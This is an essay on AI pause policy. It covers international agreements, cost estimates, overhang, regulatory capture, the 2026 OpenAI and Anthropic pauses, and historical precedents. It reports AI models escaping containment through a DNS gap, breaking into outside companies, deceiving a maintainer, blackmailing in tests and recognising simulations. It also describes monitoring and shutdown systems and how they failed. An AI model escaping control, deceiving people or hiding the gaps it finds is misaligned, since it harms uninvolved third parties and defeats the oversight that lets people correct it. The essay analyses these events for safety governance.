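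The point about negotiating time is strong, but the point about thousands of developers is weaker because very few of them have enough chips to train a frontier model, though better algorithms will gradually increase that number. The Fudan analysis also notes that eight American companies agreed in May to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Those agreements cover using models, not training them, but a Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that American inspectors would reveal what was happening on those networks.

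China has supported cooperation on AI safety. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, recognising that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. The Chinese and US governments can therefore agree on some dangers, but none of these steps limits what a Chinese lab may train.

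A US–China hotline for AI incidents has a more modest purpose. If agents from an American lab broke into a Chinese network, an American official could quickly call to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. That might stop China from mistaking an accident for an act of war. The call would not show that the lab had shut the agents down, so the hotline would be more useful with an agreed way to share technical evidence.

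Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, told American television that he hoped Chinese developers would reach the same conclusions as their American counterparts, which would make it easy for both sides to slow down. That hope is optimistic, because even if both sides reach those conclusions, each has to believe that the other has. Garekar (2026) thought global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. An incident could persuade both governments that the danger is real, but it could also make each blame the other, particularly if investigators took months to establish the cause.

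### Plan A, inspections and sabotage

The most ambitious proposal for cooperation is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown as part of a deal among all the major powers. Companies in several countries would slowly develop more capable systems over perhaps a decade or more. They would disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. The plan would also spread power among more companies and countries.

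This openness would make a secret race harder, and countries that were behind would have less to fear from the leader. But the leader would give away much of its advantage. If the agreement then collapsed, several countries would be close together and know each other's methods. Teams in the 2013 model take the fewest safety precautions in roughly these conditions.

The main objection to Plan A is political. The agreement would have to survive at least three American presidential elections before 2040, and a president who thinks that "whoever wins AI wins" would not sign it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair reason to publish the plan, and a crisis could change what politicians will accept. But Plan A offers little help to a government that has to decide about a suspect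 model this month.

A narrower treaty could limit training and send inspectors to check compliance, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. A country might still hide a project, and detecting it would not be enough to enforce the treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which Anthropic cited as a precedent, had intrusive inspections and led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating it, and the dispute lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019. Five years is far too long for frontier AI, so a treaty on training would need to specify in advance what the other parties could do within weeks of a violation, such as resuming their own work or cutting off the supply of chips.

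In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence by sabotage. They argue that a state can disable a rival's bid for AI dominance, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the leading powers are already in it. A state would hold back because it expected any attempt to build superintelligence first to fail. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how such threats might sustain cooperation.

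In the opening game, if sabotage would reduce the value of racing alone from 8 to 1, racing alone becomes worse than a joint pause once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds about 29%. The threat of sabotage is attractive where trust is low because no inspector has to enter the other country.

But the attack might start a war between nuclear powers. Suppose a country harmed by a rival's race can raise its position from 1 to 5 by attacking, but a war would lower it by 50. It gains from attacking only if the chance of war is below about 7%. A rival that thinks the risk is higher may ignore the threat. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because a training run for a better coding assistant can look much like one for a system meant to dominate the world. Spies might mistake one for the other, or miss a project spread over many sites. And the threat would not stop a misaligned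 model that both governments consider harmless.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests a less violent punishment, which is to start racing again. Fudenberg and Koh show that at middling levels of danger, this threat can be enough to keep both sides from racing. A government could try this on a small scale by pausing for less time than its lead over a rival country and publishing what it had found. It could offer to extend the pause if the rival stopped comparable work and admitted inspectors. If the rival refused, the government could resume while still ahead, provided it had fixed the fault that prompted the pause.

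## What a pause costs

Even a pause that preserves the national lead harms someone, and who it harms depends on what the government stops. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 hurt customers who were already using those models. If officials had stopped a training run instead, customers would have noticed nothing until the next model came out late.

| What stops | Who pays first | What they lose |
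| --- | --- | --- |
| One training run | The developer | Some use of its chips, and time |
| Staff use of one model | The developer's researchers | Their best assistant, including for safety work |
| Release of a finished model | The developer and would-be customers | Sales and better tools |
| A model already on sale | Existing customers | Tools their work depends on |
| All frontier training, for years | Investors, chipmakers and builders | Expected profits and much of the data centre boom |

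### Three months without training

Anthropic's October filing to sell shares allows a rough estimate of the cost if the government had stopped all the company's training for three months. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported that the company took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute.

A pause would leave some chips idle. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If the same share holds for Anthropic, about $4.1 billion of that quarter's compute went to research and other internal work. Only part of this was training, so $4.1 billion is a high estimate of what a pause would waste. Anthropic would still have to pay for most of it, because 70% of its $630 billion in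 infrastructure contracts are non-cancellable. Willison (2026) quoted a SpaceX filing that describes a looser deal, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and either side can leave on 90 days' notice, but the pause would end before the notice period did.

The pause would also delay revenue from new models. If revenue normally grows by $2 billion each quarter, half of that growth comes from new models, and the company stays one quarter behind schedule for a year before catching up, it would lose $1 billion a quarter, or $4 billion in all. Adding the cost of the idle chips brings the total to about $8 billion, a sixth of a year's revenue at the second-quarter rate.

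The growth figure is the weakest assumption. EconoTimes reports first-half revenue of $16.3 billion (*Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), so second-quarter revenue was more than double the first quarter's. Mowshowitz says growth slowed in the third quarter (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If revenue grew by $6 billion a quarter, the total cost of the pause would be about $16 billion.

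Customers could keep using Claude during a pause, because serving them requires only the finished models. They might get better service, since Anthropic describes its compute in its filing as "a single, fungible pool" and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. On the figures above, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion from the $1.5 billion of compute it used to serve customers. If customers took up a tenth of the freed compute at the same rate, they would pay about $3 billion. The gain could be smaller, since Anthropic also warns that leased equipment may not suit its changing needs.

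Customers lose much more if a lab also diverts the compute that serves them to safety research. Gan works out a plan in which a lab does only safety research for seven and a half months, then develops new models at the usual pace. Customers would lose about 4% of the value of five years' service, but roughly half the value of the first two years.

### Investors and the wider economy

If five companies of Anthropic's size each lost $8 billion, the $40 billion total would be about 0.12% of annual US GDP. Investors could lose far more if they took a short pause as the start of a long ban. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI and that a record third of US wealth was in those shares. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection of $10.3 trillion for AI building between 2025 and 2032, a bigger share of the economy than the railway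 boom took.

So far, however, the boom has added little to output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate its effect. Data centre building alone has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because around three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. Including the rise in share prices brings the gain to 0.6%. If the building boom and the share gains both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. Furman says this would be far from a recession, and UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the University of Hawaii.

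Furman warns that this is only one model. It assumes that a fall works roughly like a rise in reverse, but real crashes can spread through debt. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, easily enough to survive a three-month pause. But its non-cancellable contracts total about $441 billion, so a pause of several years could leave data centre owners and their lenders with large losses.

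Furman's estimate also leaves out productivity gains from using AI. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that these gains appear small so far. A short pause on training would therefore sacrifice little of today's output, but it would delay future gains, which could be much larger and which nobody can yet estimate well.

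### Lives lost to delay

At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, 15.5 million people would die during a three-month delay to superintelligence. Without the delay, superintelligence might have saved most of them. He adds that old, sick or poor people tend to have the most to gain from an early launch, so a government that prioritizes the worst-off should be more reluctant to wait.

The figure of 15.5 million assumes that each day of pause delays a cure for everything by a day. Suppose instead that a three-month pause delays superintelligence by only one month, because developers partly catch up afterwards. Suppose also that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving safely and, if it does, would quickly prevent half of all deaths. The expected loss from the pause would then be about 2 million lives.

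That is still a terrible number, but extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people. The pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000.

Medical progress also doesn't depend entirely on the newest general models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would let narrow AI systems for biology and medicine continue during a moratorium. Scientists could keep using existing general models during a pause on training. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach people.

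The argument that a pause would result in lost lives is therefore strongest against a long stop to all frontier work and very weak against a three-month stop at one company while its rivals continue. But withdrawing a model that doctors already rely on could harm patients immediately.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Surgeons normally ask the patient first, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk on their behalf. That seems right, although a dying patient might equally refuse to consent to a delay.

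### The jump when a pause ends

More chips would become available while training was paused. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean the extent to which leading labs could quickly improve their systems if allowed to, especially by training with more compute. Some fear that a pause would build up an overhang, and that AI capabilities would jump suddenly when the pause ended.

According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing about 2.2 times a year. The table assumes that this growth continues during a pause, that algorithms do not improve during it, and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as in Gan's model.

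| Length of pause | Compute at the end, compared with the start | Time then needed for what would have been the next two years' progress | Delay that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 22 months | 1.4 months |
| 1 year | 2.2 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| 3 years | 10.6 times | 9.5 months | 21.5 months |

A three-month pause would cause almost no jump. After a three-year pause, developers would move two and a half times as fast as they would have without it, leaving them much less time to notice a fault in one model before building the next.

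The growth rate is open to dispute. If only the price of computing improved, so that a dollar bought twice as much compute every two and a half years, developers would have 2.3 times the compute for the same money after a three-year pause. A reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* suggested 64 times, assuming Nvidia would release three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last.

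*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause would also reduce investment in infrastructure and the number of people entering the field, both of which progress needs, so progress would not simply jump back to the old trend when the pause ended. Jeffrey Heninger looked for similar jumps in other technologies in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* and found none. This is mildly reassuring, but it's hard to think of another technology whose main input more than doubles every year.

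A jump in capabilities after a pause may not increase the total danger. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70% even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab waits while its model is still fairly weak and then spends less time at the dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance. These results assume that moving twice as fast is no more than twice as dangerous per month. If speed also makes people miss warning signs, the overhang worry could be right.

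Growing compute also weakens an agreement between rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which compute doubles every six months. At the start of a joint pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Two years in, it would need less than six, leaving the leader less time to respond to cheating. Cooperation would no longer be worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. If both countries did verified safety research during the pause, it would remain worthwhile for about 25 months, and cheaper monitoring would extend that further.

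### Whether pauses backfire

*AI pause will likely backfire*, a September 2023 essay by AI researcher Nora Belrose, is the best-known safety argument against a pause. Belrose argued that alignment research depends on trying ideas on real systems, and that a pause would restrict researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose expected chips to keep improving in the meantime, creating an overhang that could let AI capabilities jump when the pause ended. Work would also go underground or move to countries with looser rules, Belrose argued, and the least safety-conscious researchers would follow it, even if only remotely. Belrose also thought that a worldwide pause would need enforcement strong enough to risk permanent tyranny.

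The argument that researchers need capable models to study has held up well. They could not have learned from GPT-4 how 1,200 agents would organise an attack on a company, and the British researchers who studied Mythos 5's misbehaviour had to run the model repeatedly. But this is now mainly an argument against switching off existing models, because researchers would still have plenty of misbehaviour to study if governments paused training in late 2026.

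Belrose's optimism about alignment has held up less well. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned, and said that training would almost surely make any secret plan to kill people less likely. Investigators of the 2026 incidents found no such plan, so the incidents don't disprove the second claim, but they do show that ordinary training can leave a model willing to attack strangers. Belrose also expected progress to be gradual unless a pause disrupted it. Since then, AI has taken over much of the work of building AI, so continuing without a pause could also produce the fast progress Belrose feared.

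A pause might move work to less careful developers, but this is harder to know. A secret start-up would struggle to get enough chips, but an established company with looser standards could take customers and staff from one that stopped. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security might push work into the military, where fewer outsiders could examine it.

### Who gains power

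A pause might also benefit the companies it is meant to restrain. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes David Sacks accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for state rules that hurt start-ups. Fixed costs favour big companies. A $20 million safety review would take 0.04% of Anthropic's annualised second-quarter revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in yearly sales. A freeze on training would also stop anyone from overtaking the leaders.

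The companies answer that they want rules only for the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared proposals that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis published this summer, and none of the proposals included a broad crackdown. This answer is a good one for a small firm that builds products on other companies' models, but it is less reassuring for a firm that hopes to develop frontier models itself.

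Some kinds of regulator would be easier for the AI industry to capture than others. Hassabis proposes a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, starting with voluntary reviews. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opens, while Altman prefers a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. Hassabis's body seems the most likely of the three to be lenient with the industry, because it would depend on the industry's money.

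Anthropic's filing lends some support to Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can improve itself. A rule that bound everyone would therefore protect it. But a long training pause would threaten the growth behind its expected valuation of nearly $2 trillion. A company seeking only its own advantage would probably ask for licensing and oppose a pause, so the charge is more convincing as an objection to licensing than to a pause.

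Officials can also misuse the power to pause. *What's Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* argues that unexplained orders like the one in June will make companies delay new models, because they can't tell what might trigger a ban. The public would then go without useful tools that no official had restricted.

Long pauses require more control than short ones. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $6 million in ten years, so inspectors would then have to watch universities and ordinary businesses. A government with that much access could use it for other purposes. An order stopping one company's training for 90 days would not require such surveillance. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett considers an indefinite pause much worse than a brief one and worries that campaigning for an unspecified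 pause makes an indefinite one more likely.

### The cost of carrying on

Not pausing also harms people, largely those who had no say. OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face and, Axios reported, the cloud provider Modal Labs. Neither company had agreed to take part in the test.

The estimates above show how bad a disaster would have to be to justify a pause on financial grounds. In the earlier example, the suspicion has a 5% chance of being right, and if it is, a pause lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. The pause therefore lowers the overall chance by half a percentage point. At a cost of $8 billion, it is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $1.6 trillion, or 160,000 deaths at $10 million a life. A pause by five such companies, with the same effect on the risk, would be worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than five times as much. Both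 losses are far smaller than extinction, so the case for a short pause doesn't depend on believing that AI might kill everyone.

Continuing development can also concentrate power. If one company automates its research first and nobody can make it stop, its executives may gain more control over other people's lives than any regulator would have had.

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people will be less willing to accept one later, when it could do more good. But if governments wait for a disaster, they will probably act in a hurry and under public pressure. The June order suggests how badly designed such a pause could be.

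## What the time gained is used for, and how a pause ends

Whether a pause does more good than harm depends mostly on what people do with the extra months. Researchers may find the fault in a suspect model and engineers may improve its containment, but a company may just wait and then restart where it left off. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 give some evidence of what can be done in a few weeks, and show how hard it is to judge when a pause should end.

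### Whether today's models can teach researchers enough

Amodei saw little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He would also use the time for public debate about how society wants to use AI.

Amodei still opposes a general stop. In November he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and is not a fixed probability. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the industry's best practice "woefully inadequate" for a race to superintelligence.

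The main reply to Amodei is that the hardest problems will appear only in stronger systems. A lie detector may work on a model that lies clumsily and fail on one that lies well, and researchers can't find out until somebody has built the more deceptive model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI does much of the safety research. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence.

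The evidence so far partly supports both sides. In 2025, models blackmailed fictional executives in staged tests, and a year later Mythos 5 deceived a real software maintainer, so tests on weaker models gave a useful warning about a stronger one. But replaying that incident, which had worked as a test on older models, became unreliable with GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often, as Amodei's critics would predict.

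A made-up example shows what follows if both sides are partly right. Suppose a future system will have 100 serious faults, of which researchers can see 40 in today's models and the other 60 only in the next generation. Suppose six months of work removes half of the visible faults, and a government can pause development for a total of 12 months.

- If it spends all 12 months now, 10 of the visible faults remain and the 60 hidden ones are untouched, which leaves 70.
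- If it spends six months now and six after the next generation arrives, 40 remain.
- If it saves all 12 months for the next generation, only 25 remain.

If developers saved the whole pause for later, they would build and run the stronger system with all 100 faults in it. Although that option looks best, splitting the time would be safer if the system could do serious damage before the later pause began. The example supports several pauses, each after a clear rise in capability, over a single long one. OpenAI seems to expect something similar. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company thinks it will have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

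Häggström, who wants development to stop, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Häggström took Amodei's September plan as an offer to slow to about 50 km/h, but thinks the November details amount to about 85. Slowing down is not enough if nobody knows where the edge is. But stopping helps only if the fog lifts in the meantime or the driver uses the time to draw a map. The value of a pause therefore depends partly on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have.

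### Quick repairs and slow explanations

Engineers closed security holes fairly quickly in 2026. OpenAI restarted its most capable training runs 11 days after a model got past its barriers in September. A training delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters. That number is weak evidence of how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a lot of useful work had been left undone for lack of time.

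Finding out why a model misbehaved took longer. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack published their findings 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in it, and they had not examined how the behaviour arose in training. Anthropic took roughly two months to withdraw its mistaken first explanation of its own incidents. A 30-day pause would have ended before either event.

Nobody has a good measure of how long it takes to make a model's behaviour reliably better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, severe misbehaviour fell from about 80% of runs to about 30% with Mythos 5.1, which came out three months later. If the rate kept falling by the same proportion every three months, it would reach 1% after about ten more months. However, this extrapolates from two points, and the newer model recognised the simulation in every run where it misbehaved, so it is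 unclear what either percentage measures. The ten-month estimate also covers a single known fault, whereas Lifland's estimate of many years is for faults that nobody has seen yet.

A pause can also gain much less time than its length suggests. Lifland and his colleagues modelled Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because only pretraining is delayed. Anthropic's researchers continue other experiments, helped by AI that METR found was nearly doubling the pace of progress, and the postponed run can use what they discover.

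The delay may still be worth more than three days' safety. Anthropic wanted the time primarily to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and it makes sense to strengthen security before there are more valuable weights to steal. A government considering a similar order should therefore decide whether it wants more time before dangerous systems exist, or a particular job finished before the next step. Delaying one training run can allow time to finish that job while barely postponing dangerous systems.

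### The pauses of 2026

| Announced | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for going ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the coming model Astra could be critically good at hacking | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Stronger security and monitoring; more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
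| 25 September, OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A research model reached an outside chatbot | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Validated fixes and further simulated attacks |
| 28 September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' worries about unauthorised behaviour | No date given | Meeting the company's own safety standard |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; a decision to raise its standards | At least six weeks, to January | The company's satisfaction with its progress |

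The August pause was more abrupt at first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped its frontier models from running in research whenever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart, and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting. OpenAI wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs before starting its largest planned one.

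OpenAI also changed how it monitors models. Before July, its closest monitoring had covered internal use and frontier training, but not every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. An alert should reach staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run (Fortune, 2026). The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, so part of the slowdown continued after the pause ended.

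The new system failed five weeks later. A model in a restricted training environment was trying to answer a research question when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, about five times as long as the August rule allowed, until someone stopped it by hand. The August pause had improved detection, but OpenAI had restarted with a shutdown mechanism that it apparently hadn't tested well enough.

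After the September pause, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the live internet and had its strongest models attack the barriers continually. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model is running and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system is also designed to halt output if it fails. This addresses the fault of 20 September, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the model. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff spend another 30 checking it, the model will have been running for an hour before that decision.

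Using the strongest models to test the barriers makes sense because they are good at finding gaps. OpenAI listed some of what they found in October, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain a program), new routes to the internet, and ways to send messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. But a misaligned model could find a gap and not report it, so a test that reports no gaps would need confirmation from human experts or a different company's model.

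During the September pause OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was close to release. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI ended the training pause three days later, but that did not settle whether customers should get this model. A government would also need separate conditions for resuming training and for releasing a model.

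Anthropic's position changed over the same months. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It had already disclosed three break-ins by its own models and found a fourth that month. By November it had decided that its standards were too low for training the next generation. Lotz reported Amodei's assurance that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had caused the delay. Pausing without an incident is more cautious than waiting for a break-in, but it gives outsiders less evidence for judging whether the problem is fixed.

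### Who decided, and what outsiders could check

The companies made all these decisions themselves. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level, regardless of release plans. This gave OpenAI a written reason to act when it concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached that level. But the leaders who decided when the work was safe to resume were also responsible for the company's revenue.

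Outsiders could check very little. The public learned of the September pause five days after it began. OpenAI's report on the escape is fairly believable because it included the failed shutdown, which a company interested only in its image might have left out. But OpenAI published its description of the new barriers on 23 October, three weeks after training restarted. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside.

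Anthropic's delay raised the same doubt. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose so public a deception. That is plausible, but if the pause simply fit the normal schedule, there would be no lie to expose. METR's staff inside Anthropic could settle the question by comparing the new timetable with the one from before the decision.

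### Pauses in four other fields

| Pause | Trigger | Who stopped the work | Length | Exit condition | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | A plan to put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into bacteria | The scientists themselves | About seven months | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Most work resumed under strict rules, with no known disaster |
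| US funding of gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Accidents in federal laboratories, and experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets | The White House and the health department | Three years and two months | A new federal review policy | Funding became available case by case, and the dispute continued |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | Two crashes that killed 346 people | National aviation regulators | 20 months in the United States | Approved changes to software, wiring and pilot training | The aircraft returned to service |
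| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Fear of fallout and of the arms race | The US, Soviet and British governments | 34 months | None agreed; negotiators hoped for a treaty | The Soviet Union resumed testing; a partial ban followed in 1963 |

The pause on recombinant DNA research is the most encouraging case. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment that joined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They sorted experiments by estimated risk instead of trying to prove the work safe, and matched each group to a level of containment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these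 ideas into rules for the researchers it funded, and it began relaxing them in 1979 as the evidence became more reassuring.

OpenAI's job-by-job restart in August followed much the same principle. But AI developers face problems that the biologists of 1974 did not. An AI system may look for gaps in the laboratory's defences, and large companies depend on the next experiment. AI also changes faster than the biologists' subject did. Each new generation may be more dangerous than the last, so a developer can't assume that the rules will loosen with experience.

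The gain-of-function pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread between mammals. NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten continue. A federal advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, but officials took another 19 months to adopt a policy and lift the pause. Much of the delay therefore came from the government's own procedures. The dispute later resumed, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for such dangerous research.

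The US government could stop these experiments by withholding funding, but that wouldn't stop AI companies that raise their own money. The two cases are more alike in how hard it is to define what to pause. Officials had to identify experiments by their expected results, which scientists complained they often couldn't predict. Developers starting a training run also don't know exactly what the model will be able to do.

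The Boeing case involved a regulator with legal authority, a known fault and a testable repair. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Before the aircraft could return to service, Boeing had to make the software compare two sensors and limit how far it could override the pilots. The FAA had earlier delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, but this time it reserved final approval of each new plane for its own inspectors. European and Chinese regulators ran their own reviews and took longer.

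Aircraft are easier to test than AI models, which may behave better when they recognise a test. Investigators could also trace the 737 MAX crashes to one system, while nobody can yet identify the part of a model that made it attack a stranger's computer. Even with these advantages, the repair covered only the fault that regulators knew about. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a manufacturing failure unrelated to the software.

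Of the four, only the nuclear moratorium was between rivals. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year at a time if the Soviet Union did the same. At the end of 1959 he declared the United States free to resume but promised to give notice, and from then on the pause had no end date or condition. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States tested underground within two weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

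Each side could use seismometers and air samples to detect most of the other's nuclear tests from outside its territory, but nobody can detect a training run that way. However, a developer with saved weights and idle chips could restart within hours, so a rival that restarted by surprise would not necessarily gain a seven-month advantage. Governments agreeing to an AI pause could copy Eisenhower's promise of notice, with a fixed notice period of, say, 30 days, and have inspectors in place to check whether anyone was preparing to restart early.

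### Dates, votes and proof

A pause can end on a fixed date, continue only if officials vote to renew it, or last until the developer meets a safety standard. A fixed date is the easiest to enforce and plan around, but researchers may not finish their work by then. Suppose they need three months on average to find and fix a fault, with the same chance of success each week until they fix it. A 90-day pause would then end with the fault still there 37% of the time. Doubling the pause would reduce that to about 14%. A fixed date also makes the pause longer than necessary when researchers succeed early. On average, about 33 of the 90 days would come after the repair.

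When a pause depends on a vote, the most important detail is what happens if nobody acts. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire unless the government justified renewing them, while those under the AI Kill Switch Act would stay in force until the developer made a successful case for lifting them. Either way, renewal can become a habit. If officials approved 90% of 90-day renewals regardless of the evidence, about 28% of pauses would survive 12 renewals, or roughly three years. Requiring a new written finding for each renewal, published where possible, would make this habit harder to sustain.

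A pause that ends only when developers prove their systems are safe could easily become a permanent ban, since no developer can yet provide that proof. OpenAI treats rigorous safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't face.

A weaker standard, such as passing a test, can let a misaligned model through. If a test catches 80% of misaligned models and the developer can retry after every failure, a misaligned model would pass at least one of five attempts about 67% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, because the developer learns from each failure and may use that knowledge either to remove the fault or to train the model on the test. The regulator should therefore keep some tests secret, count every failed attempt as evidence, and ask what changed between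 attempts.

The most workable condition for ending a pause is probably a narrow one tied to the event that prompted it. After the September escape, officials could have required OpenAI to reproduce the incident, close the gap, let an outside team attack the new barriers for a set period, and show in unannounced drills that the shutdown worked. Some of these requirements can be tested statistically. If a shutdown system works in 100 realistic drills in a row, officials can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 3% of the time. They can't be as confident about a model's motives. A narrow condition can also miss the next fault, as one did at Boeing, so the order should set out what monitoring continues after the restart and what would stop the work again.

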